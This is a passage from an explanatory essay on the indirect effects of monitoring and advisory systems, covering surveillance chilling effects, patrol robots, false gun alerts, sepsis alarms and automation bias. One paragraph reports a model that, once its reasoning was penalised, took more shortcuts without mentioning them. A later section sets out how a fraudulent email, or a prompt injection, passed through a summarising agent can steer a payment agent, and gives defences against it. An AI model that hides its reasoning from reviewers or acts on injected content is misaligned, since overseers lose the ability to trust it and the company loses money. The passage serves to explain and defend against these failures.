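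News also drives interest in terrorism, so some of the fall could be readers losing interest after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Wikipedia's public counts also left out its mobile site at the time, and readers were moving to phones. That would help explain a gradual decline, but not a sudden drop in one month. Penney didn't find the same fall in comparison groups of less sensitive articles, which makes both explanations less likely. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) found a similar pattern in Google searches from 41 countries, where searches that people rated as sensitive fell most.

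The two studies are decent evidence that the effect is real, and weaker evidence about its size. Both are about government surveillance, and people may worry less about an office assistant. But one detail applies to office assistants too. The agency had been collecting data for years before June 2013, and readers changed their habits when they heard about it, so a camera that has never been switched on could have the same effect on people who think it is recording.

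### Monitoring at work

Employers want monitoring to change behaviour, so they have a reason to measure whether it does. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 70 samples of workers and reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that a monitored worker scores higher than an unmonitored one when both are picked at random, assuming groups of equal size and bell-shaped scores. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

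| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Chance that the monitored worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 44% |
| Stress | 0.11 | 56% |
| Performance | −0.01 | 49% |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or slacking | 0.09 | 55% |

Monitored workers are slightly more stressed and less satisfied, and they perform no better. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion about stress and performance in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, which covers 94 samples with 23,461 people. Their review shares many studies with the one behind the first findings, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. Ravid and colleagues also found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less intrusively.

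Many of the underlying studies are surveys taken at one moment, so managers may have installed monitors because staff were already misbehaving. Others are short experiments on students, who can't lose their jobs. An average near zero can also hide large effects in both directions. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. Theft fell and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because waiters who could no longer steal put more effort into selling. So monitoring can work when it measures a specific behavior that management wants to stop. The averages are a better guide to general-purpose monitoring, such as software that scores how busy someone looks.

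People may react differently to being watched by an AI system than by a person. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Schlund and Zitek asked participants to come up with ideas while supposedly being monitored by either a person or an AI system. Over 30% of those with the AI monitor criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those with a human monitor, and the AI group produced fewer ideas. The resistance largely disappeared when the researchers presented the monitoring as a way to give people feedback rather than judge them. These were brief tasks with little at stake, but they suggest that a monitor's purpose matters about as much as its permissions.

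### Monitoring that feeds into training

Developers also observe AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for problems such as shortcuts, where a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. If training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it.

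Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

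## Robots sent only to observe

A camera on a wall affects people through what it records and what they believe it records. A robot carrying the same camera can also hit people or get in their way, even if nobody looks at the pictures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme omits these physical effects by scoring a physical observer at zero.

Many robots have to keep acting just to stay where they are. A hovering drone pushes air down with a force equal to its own weight, and a two-legged robot constantly adjusts its balance. A wheeled robot can stand still, but it takes up space, gives off heat and drains its battery.

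The K5, a security robot made by the Californian company Knightscope, is about as close to a pure observer as a mobile robot gets. It patrols with cameras, microphones and a thermal sensor, and has no arms. Knightscope lists the current model at 420 pounds (190.5 kg), with a top speed of 3 miles an hour (1.34 m/s), an ordinary walking pace. It has to recharge every two and a half to three hours. At top speed its kinetic energy is

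*E* = ½*mv*² = ½ × 190.5 × 1.34² ≈ 171 joules

A 10 kg sack of rice has about the same energy after falling 1.7 metres. Stopping the robot within 10 centimetres takes an average force of about 1,710 newtons, roughly the weight of two adults. At 1 mile an hour the energy is only 19 joules, because energy grows with the square of the speed. Driving slowly is therefore a simple and effective safety measure, though a slow robot takes longer to get out of the way.

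### Patrol robots

On 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His mother said that the robot hit his head, that he fell face down, and that the robot kept moving and ran over his right foot, which swelled but didn't break (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*).

Knightscope (2016) said the robot veered left to avoid the boy, who then ran backwards into it. The company said the robot then stopped and the boy fell. It reported a scrape and a bruise with minor swelling, and apologised for a "freakish accident". The shopping centre's robots were out of service during the investigation, according to the BBC's *Robot runs over toddler in shopping centre*.

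The robot's data don't settle whether it kept moving. Knightscope pointed out that the sensors had raised no vibration alert and that the motors hadn't cut out as they would on meeting an obstacle. This could mean that the contact was slight, or that a toddler weighs too little to trigger either response. The robot weighed 136 kg and would press down on a foot it rolled onto, however slowly it moved. Its kinetic energy, probably around 14 joules at its typical speed of about 1 mile an hour, is therefore a poor guide to this kind of injury.

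On 17 July 2017, a Knightscope K5 robot left its patrol zone in Washington, D.C., and drove into a fountain. The company ruled out foul play and rain, and blamed software that should have detected a slipping wheel. The same year, an animal charity in San Francisco gave up its patrol robot, which had been using public sidewalks without the city's approval, according to Business Insider.

In Huntington Park, California, a bystander pressed the emergency button on a K5 to alert the police to a fight in which a woman was hurt. The robot did not act on it, according to the AI Incident Database. The police chief told NBC News in 2019 that the button wasn't yet connected to his department. Such a robot can delay help simply by being there, because people may press its button instead of phoning the police.

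### Camera drones

A much lighter machine can do more damage if it hits something moving fast. On 9 January 2025, a camera drone struck a firefighting plane over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and tore a hole in its wing, putting the plane out of service for several days. Federal prosecutors said the drone's owner launched it from a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, and lost sight of it after flying it more than 2.5 kilometres. He pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. His lawyers said he accepted responsibility, and that a feature meant to keep the drone out of restricted airspace had failed.

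A person was flying this drone, so the case is not evidence about AI pilots, but an autonomous drone on the same route would have been just as dangerous to the plane. The drone weighed about a quarter of a kilogram. If the plane was flying at 60 metres a second, the impact energy was about ½ × 0.25 × 60² = 450 joules, more than twice the kinetic energy of a K5 at top speed. A drone can also interfere with firefighting without hitting anything, because American fire agencies ground their aircraft when they see one nearby.

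Drones can also fall. At a World Cup slalom in Italy on 22 December 2015, a drone filming the race crashed just behind the Austrian skier Marcel Hirscher, who was unhurt. The company responsible for the broadcast suspected radio interference, and the International Ski Federation banned camera drones from its races.

### Why stopping isn't neutral

Designers often make a robot stop when it meets something it can't handle, but a drone that loses power in the air falls. In 2018 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warned that some DJI Matrice 200 drones, a model used for inspections and police work, had lost all power while their batteries still showed time remaining. Without air resistance, a 1 kg drone falling from 30 metres would hit the ground with about 294 joules of kinetic energy.

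Stopping is safer for a machine on wheels, but it may stop in a bad place. The clearest cases involve delivery robots, which aren't observers, although a patrol robot would take up the same space. In Pittsburgh in 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a road when she found a Starship delivery robot motionless on the curb cut, the ramp between road and sidewalk. She writes in CityLab (2019) that the light turned green while she was still in the street, and that she had to force her chair up the curb beside the ramp.

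Pittsburgh City Paper reports that Starship first apologised and blamed a mapping problem, but withdrew the apology after reviewing video. Testing later resumed with routes that left more space at crosswalks, according to CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*.

Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes a stop that caused a collision. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney was trying to steer his mobility scooter around a Serve Robotics robot in West Hollywood when it moved into his path and braked. He ran into it, and said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since. Serve expressed regret and promised improvements. Serve said the robot got in his way because of a system designed to predict where pedestrians would go and yield to them, and that the robot then detected a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which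 the company calls its "fail-safe state".

The best evidence on what happens when many machines stop comes from robotaxis, although they carry passengers and are not observers. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in traffic.

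*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures that Waymo disclosed to the state regulator. The 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold.

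Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A fleet of patrol robots that stop and ask for help when something looks wrong could fail in the same way, since an earthquake or a fire would make them all stop and ask at once.

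The harm is hard to measure because the blackout itself caused traffic jams and extra emergency calls. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, when there was no blackout. To isolate the cars' effect, we would need to know how the same blackout would have gone without them.

### Three baselines

An effect is a difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so measuring one requires a baseline. An observing robot's effects can be measured against at least three baselines: the robot is absent, present but switched off, or present and behaving as its designers intended.

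Suppose a museum's patrol robot stops wherever it is when the fire alarm sounds, as its manual specifies. The alarm goes off during an evening event, and the robot stops in front of a fire exit. The guests have to use another door and take a minute longer to get out. Staff also park the robot in front of that exit when it is switched off.

| Baseline | The exit under that baseline | Delay attributed to the robot |
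|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | Clear | One minute |
| Robot present and switched off | Blocked by the parked robot | None |
| Robot present and behaving as intended | Blocked, because the robot stops at the alarm | None |

Only the first baseline counts the blocked exit as an effect of the robot. The second baseline would count it too if staff parked the robot in a cupboard instead.

Each baseline suits a different decision. An engineer looking for a fault should compare the robot's behaviour with what was intended, and switching the robot off helps to separate the effects of its software from those of its body. When the museum is deciding whether to have a robot at all, it should compare the robot with an empty corridor, or with a human guard if it would otherwise hire one. This comparison also includes any benefits of the robot, such as noticing the fire early.

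Companies that investigate their own robots tend to judge them against how they were meant to behave. In its explanation, Serve counts the robot's movement into Chaney's path as a failure because the robot was supposed to yield. Chaney ran into the robot after it came to a full stop, but the stop was intended, so by that standard it wasn't a failure.

### What safety standards cover

Robot safety standards deal mainly with contact, speed and distance, whatever the robot's job. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, describes two main ways to protect someone near a moving robot. The robot can stay far enough away to stop before touching the person, or its designers can limit the force and pressure of any contact.

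The minimum distance between a person and a robot is the sum of how far the person could walk before the robot stops, how far the robot travels before and during braking, and allowances for measurement error and the person's reach. Suppose a robot moving at 1.34 m/s needs 0.2 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to brake steadily, and a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The person covers 1.12 metres, and the robot covers 0.27 metres before braking and 0.34 metres during it. They have to start at least 1.73 metres apart, plus the allowances, whether the robot carries a camera or a steel beam.

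A robot in a busy shopping centre can't keep that distance, so it has to rely on low speed and gentle contact. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 draw on pain tests with 100 healthy adults, so they make sense in a factory but give little guidance on contact with a 16-month-old.

A motionless robot satisfies rules like these, even on a curb cut. Fire codes and disability law address blocked exits and ramps, but they apply mostly to whoever runs the building or the street, and a robot's designer may never consult them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for robot safety, write that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. They call for methods that model the further consequences of a robot's actions. One of their examples is a robot handing a knife to a toddler, which would pass any test of contact force.

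Other recent policy work focuses on more capable robots. Perlo, Robey and colleagues argue in *Embodied AI* (2025) that rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are ill-suited to machines that act with great autonomy and keep learning. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability rules. Their examples of accidental physical harm involve breakage or collision, such as a glass of milk set down on a tilted table or a jammed swarm that runs people over.

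The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* says that research on robot safety has dealt almost entirely with narrow systems, for which safety can mean something as simple as not hitting anyone. It gives "freezing up" as an example of a failure that is merely inconvenient. Freezing was dangerous for Ackerman, who was in a road with the lights changing, though it would be only an inconvenience if the robot were tidying a kitchen.

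San Francisco's proposals to address stopped robotaxis would have regulators require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test those plans with local agencies, and disclose how often, where and for how long their cars stop. Waymo has claimed that much of this information is confidential. Similar rules would make sense for large fleets of patrol robots but would be excessive for a single robot in a car park.

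### How thin the injury record is

Few patrol robots have been in use, so there has been little opportunity to observe rare injuries. The news outlet Proof News found evidence of at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended, in a count published in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. One manufacturer, Daxbot, has moved from security patrols to surveying sidewalks for compliance with disability law. At least nine American cities have hired it, so its robots will take up space on the sidewalks they check for wheelchair access.

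Knightscope said in 2016 that its robots had operated for more than 35,000 hours without a reported incident before the collision with the toddler. If injuries happen at random at a constant rate and the first came after 35,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one injury every 9,500 hours to one every 1.4 million. For a robot on duty around the clock, that is between one injury a year and one in 158 years. The count also depends on people reporting injuries. The boy's mother said a guard had told her that the same robot had hurt another child a few days earlier, which the company's figures don't include.

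Press coverage is a poor guide to how common or serious such accidents are. The AI Incident Database lists 27 reports of the toddler's injury (*Incident 51*), 27 of a robot killing a worker at a Volkswagen plant, and 29 of the K5 in the fountain.

Claims of lasting injury may also take years to emerge. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) covers a lawsuit filed nearly three years after a collision at Arizona State University on 22 September 2023. The suit alleges that a Starship delivery robot reversed into a 73-year-old parking attendant and left her with permanent injuries. Within a year of the collision, 404 Media's *Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian, company offered promo codes to apologize* described a police report on it. According to that report, the robot started to drive away, then reversed towards her again while she was on the ground. The company offered her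 its insurance details and promotional codes for its delivery service.

Cities have begun to collect complaints themselves. Chicago, where about 100 delivery robots operate, added a category for them to its 311 service line in December 2025, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. At the end of August 2026, several Coco robots leaving their station in the city rerouted at the same time and clogged a sidewalk, and the company apologised, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A complaint line can record obstructions like this one, which injury counts miss because nobody is hurt. To calculate a complaint rate, the city would also need to know how many hours the robots spend on the street.

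## Alarms, scores and advice that others act on

A monitor that cannot move anything or write to any system can still bring armed police to a school if someone with the means to act believes its report. If a hospital tells its nurses to draw blood whenever a patient's risk score passes 40, the score determines who gets a blood test.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the share of scans that involve a real threat (*p*), the share of threats the system detects (*s*), and the share of harmless people who set it off (*f*). Out of all scans, a fraction *sp* are threats that trigger the alarm, and a fraction *f*(1 − *p*) are harmless people who trigger it. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

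PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 people a day, and one scan in ten million involves a real threat. The scanner detects 99% of threats and gives a false alarm for 0.01% of harmless people. Then

PPV = (0.99 × 0.0000001) / (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.00099

A scanner that correctly clears 99.99% of harmless people would still give staff one false alarm a day and only one true alarm in about 1,000 days, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be true.

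Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are true (the PPV). The false-alarm rate would have to fall about a thousandfold for half the alarms to be true. A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a guard looks at every flagged image and passes on 99% of the real threats but only 1% of the false alarms, the PPV rises to about 9%, and a false alarm gets through only once in 100 days.

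A low PPV doesn't make an alarm useless. Responding is worthwhile on average if

PPV × *B* > (1 − PPV) × *C*

where *B* is the benefit of responding to a true alarm and *C* is the cost of responding to a false one. For the scanner without a guard, *B* has to be about 1,000 times *C*. That is easy to satisfy if the response is a ten-second look at a picture, and much harder if it is armed officers confronting a passer-by. With missile warnings, *C* could be a nuclear war. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for each more drastic response.

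### The snack bag in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a system that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos and was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

Omnilert told The Banner, a local news outlet, that a member of its monitoring team looked at the image first and forwarded it to the school district because it closely resembled someone holding a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer,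 who called the local precinct. The first officers arrived at 7:23. Allen said that they pointed their guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the Doritos bag.

The principal hadn't noticed the cancellation. The principal had opened the video from a text message and enlarged the image, and Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the message cancelling the alert. The inspector general also found that 15 people had received the alert, according to The Banner. The district sent it to principals for awareness and expected only its trained safety staff to decide what to do.

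Each extra recipient is another person who could miss a cancellation and call the police. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 2% chance of doing so, at least one would call the police for 26% of cancelled alerts. With three recipients, the figure would be 6%. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, whose director told The Banner that "Principals are not security experts."

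Omnilert said its technology had worked as intended. Its spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and how Allen held it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general attributed the alert mainly to the position and angle of his hand, and found no bias on the grounds that the software analyses objects and not race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. Leaving race out of the software's inputs doesn't guarantee equal error rates across races, so someone would have to measure those rates to settle the question.

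Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring screened out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same alerts, fewer than one flag in 2,500 needed the police. The system therefore depends heavily on people waiting for the review to finish. The software wasn't wrong in all the remaining cases, since some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

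Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and failed to detect the gun. No court has ruled on this claim.

The Baltimore County district retrained its staff. Weeks after Allen's search, another Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School, where they found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Allen and three other students sued the company, the county and school officials on 17 November 2026. They want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*.

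### Alarm fatigue and Epic's sepsis model

People who receive many false alarms may begin to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. This reaction is partly reasonable, since about 999 in 1,000 alarms from the scanner in the earlier example would be false. But a guard who ignored them all would also miss the one real alarm.

Hospitals face this problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic, which makes electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In a 2021 outside test on 38,455 hospitalisations, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were true, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Its AUC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher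 than a random patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians hadn't discovered how poorly the model performed because they saw alerts one patient at a time.

AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

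Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the alarm threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true |
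|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But MetroHealth, where the model separated patients best, had a lower share of true alarms than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital therefore can't predict from the AUC alone how many false alarms it will get.

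The table counts only the first alarm in each visit. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and staff who checked every score above the threshold would check between 24 and 69 scores for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and tried an eight-hour period. This would spare staff many interruptions, but it could hide a patient who got worse during those hours.

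The true alarms might still be valuable, because they came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The study measured how well the model predicted sepsis, so it doesn't show whether more patients survived. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

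### Following wrong advice and ceasing to look

Alarm fatigue comes from trusting a system too little. Trusting it too much leads people to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (automation bias) and to stop looking for whatever the system is supposed to find (here called reliance).

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

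Part of this gap may come from good suggestions helping, as well as bad ones hurting. The error rate was also far higher than in systems used clinically, and no patient's health was at stake. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic. The problem is also not unique to AI. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly with wrong advice when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to AI.

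In a smaller study of reliance, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the image was clear, so a monitor can affect a decision even when it produces no alarm. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary screening.

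### Do doctors lose skill?

Reliance might also last after the system is switched off. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect polyps during colonoscopies. Once the centres had AI, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed both sets.

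In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and busier doctors may find less. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience would lose real skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the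 colon, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Differences between the patients are a less convincing explanation in one respect, because more of the later patients were men, who were more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate. But even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, compared with 28.4% earlier without it. A heavier workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI, but a loss of unaided skill wouldn't easily explain the low rate with AI.

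A later Norwegian trial found no significant loss in polyp detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before using AI and 30.0% after. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding one were 7% lower afterwards, with an uncertainty range from 24% lower to 12% higher, so the trial can't rule out a moderate decline.

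The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would be more like a habit than a lost skill, though it would still matter to patients if the system failed without warning.

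### Trials in which advice helped

The best evidence that advisory AI can help comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those that scored 10 while one read the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.

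| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, include cancers that the first screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but not whether it was better, although AusDoc and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* both report that AI reduced interval cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

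AI assistance has helped in other trials too. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised colonoscopy trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. In a trial at four stroke centres, automated detection of blocked arteries, combined with a messaging system, led doctors to start removing clots about 11 minutes sooner. The trials showing benefits are larger and better designed than the studies showing harm. Sánchez cautions that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, so harms may be harder to see.

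### What a human reviewer needs

Developers often argue that advice is safe because a person makes the final decision. That person has to reject bad advice often enough to make up for any good advice they reject. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer rejects a share *r* of its wrong recommendations and a share *q* of its right ones. If every rejection of wrong advice leads to the right decision, and all mistakes are equally costly, the review helps only if

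*er* > (1 − *e*)*q*

If a system is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the review prevents mistakes in 2.5% of cases. But a reviewer who also rejects 2% of the system's correct recommendations adds mistakes in 1.9% of cases, so the review barely helps. A reviewer who rejects 3% of them adds mistakes in 2.85% of cases, which is more than the review prevents.

In a randomised trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody tested why doctors using the model scored lower than the model alone, but some may have asked it poor questions, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Written cases leave out much of what doctors do with actual patients.

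A reviewer needs enough time to look at the evidence. The three people who cancelled the Kenwood alert took about two minutes. At that pace, one reviewer could handle at most 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift without a break. With more alerts than that, the reviewer would have to skim.

The reviewer also needs information that could reveal a mistake. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in mammography and colonoscopy because it points to a spot that the doctor can quickly check. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. The FDA's condition that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation addresses this problem, but an explanation can also increase trust without helping anyone tell right advice from wrong. Reviewers should also know how often the system's past alarms were true, which they can't tell from a single alert.

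Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to disagree. Allan Tucker, another AI professor quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that a doctor who might have to defend overruling an AI could find it less risky to agree. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. At Kenwood, the reviewers had the authority to cancel the alert and did so, but that didn't stop the principal from reporting it. The county could require the police to confirm with the safety office before responding to any Omnilert alert, though this would briefly delay the response when the gun is real.

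Training alone may not protect people from wrong advice. In one experiment, 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The experiment had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. An organisation can test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting advice it knows is wrong and counting how often they reject it. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage, which also gives staff practice at spotting something they almost never see.

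### When the recipient is an agent that can write

Some systems send their reports to another program. Suppose a company has a read-only agent that summarises emails from suppliers, and a second agent that uses the summaries to update records and pay invoices. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails the company new bank details. The first agent accurately summarises the message, and the second updates the supplier's account number and sends the next payment to the fraudster.

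The summary worked as a command even though it contained no instruction and the first agent made no mistake. Summarising may also have made the fraud harder to detect, because the second agent received the claim from a colleague's program, without the odd sender address on the original email. With a prompt injection, the fraudster could make the first agent write whatever would persuade the second.

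An assessor who rated the two agents separately would find that the first can't change anything. Together, they let anyone who can email the company influence where its money goes. The revised noninterference that allows a hospital monitor to affect a patient through a nurse would also allow that influence. But a nurse can look at the patient before acting on an alarm, while the payment agent may have nothing to check the summary against.

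Software doesn't get alarm fatigue, so it will keep acting on false alarms as long as they arrive. If an agent connected to the scanner in the earlier example locked the building after every alarm, it would do so about 1,000 times for each real threat. Automatic action would also leave less time for corrections. If an agent had automatically forwarded the Kenwood alert to the police, it would have done so at 7:04, two minutes before the reviewers finished cancelling it.

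One defence is to limit what the first agent can report. If it can only label each email as an invoice, a complaint, a question or other, each report carries at most 2 bits (log₂ 4). A fraudster who completely controlled the agent could choose only among those four labels and couldn't supply an account number. The payment agent would take account numbers from a list that incoming email can't change. This works well for sorting mail, but it discards the details that make a summary useful.

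If the second agent needs those details, the company can check writes instead. A person could approve every change of bank account after phoning the supplier on a number already on file, while routine payments to known accounts go through without approval. Suppliers rarely change banks, so the reviewer would have few requests and enough time to phone about each one.

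## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast that a bank will run out of cash can cause the shortage it predicts, because customers who read it may withdraw their savings from a bank that would otherwise have been fine. By contrast, nothing the police do can make a false gun alert true, because the object in the picture was already a bag of crisps.

A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a lender whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The lender therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts social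 distancing, which prevents the rise. Judged by accuracy, the lender's model looks better than the Covid forecast, although the forecast may have saved lives.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

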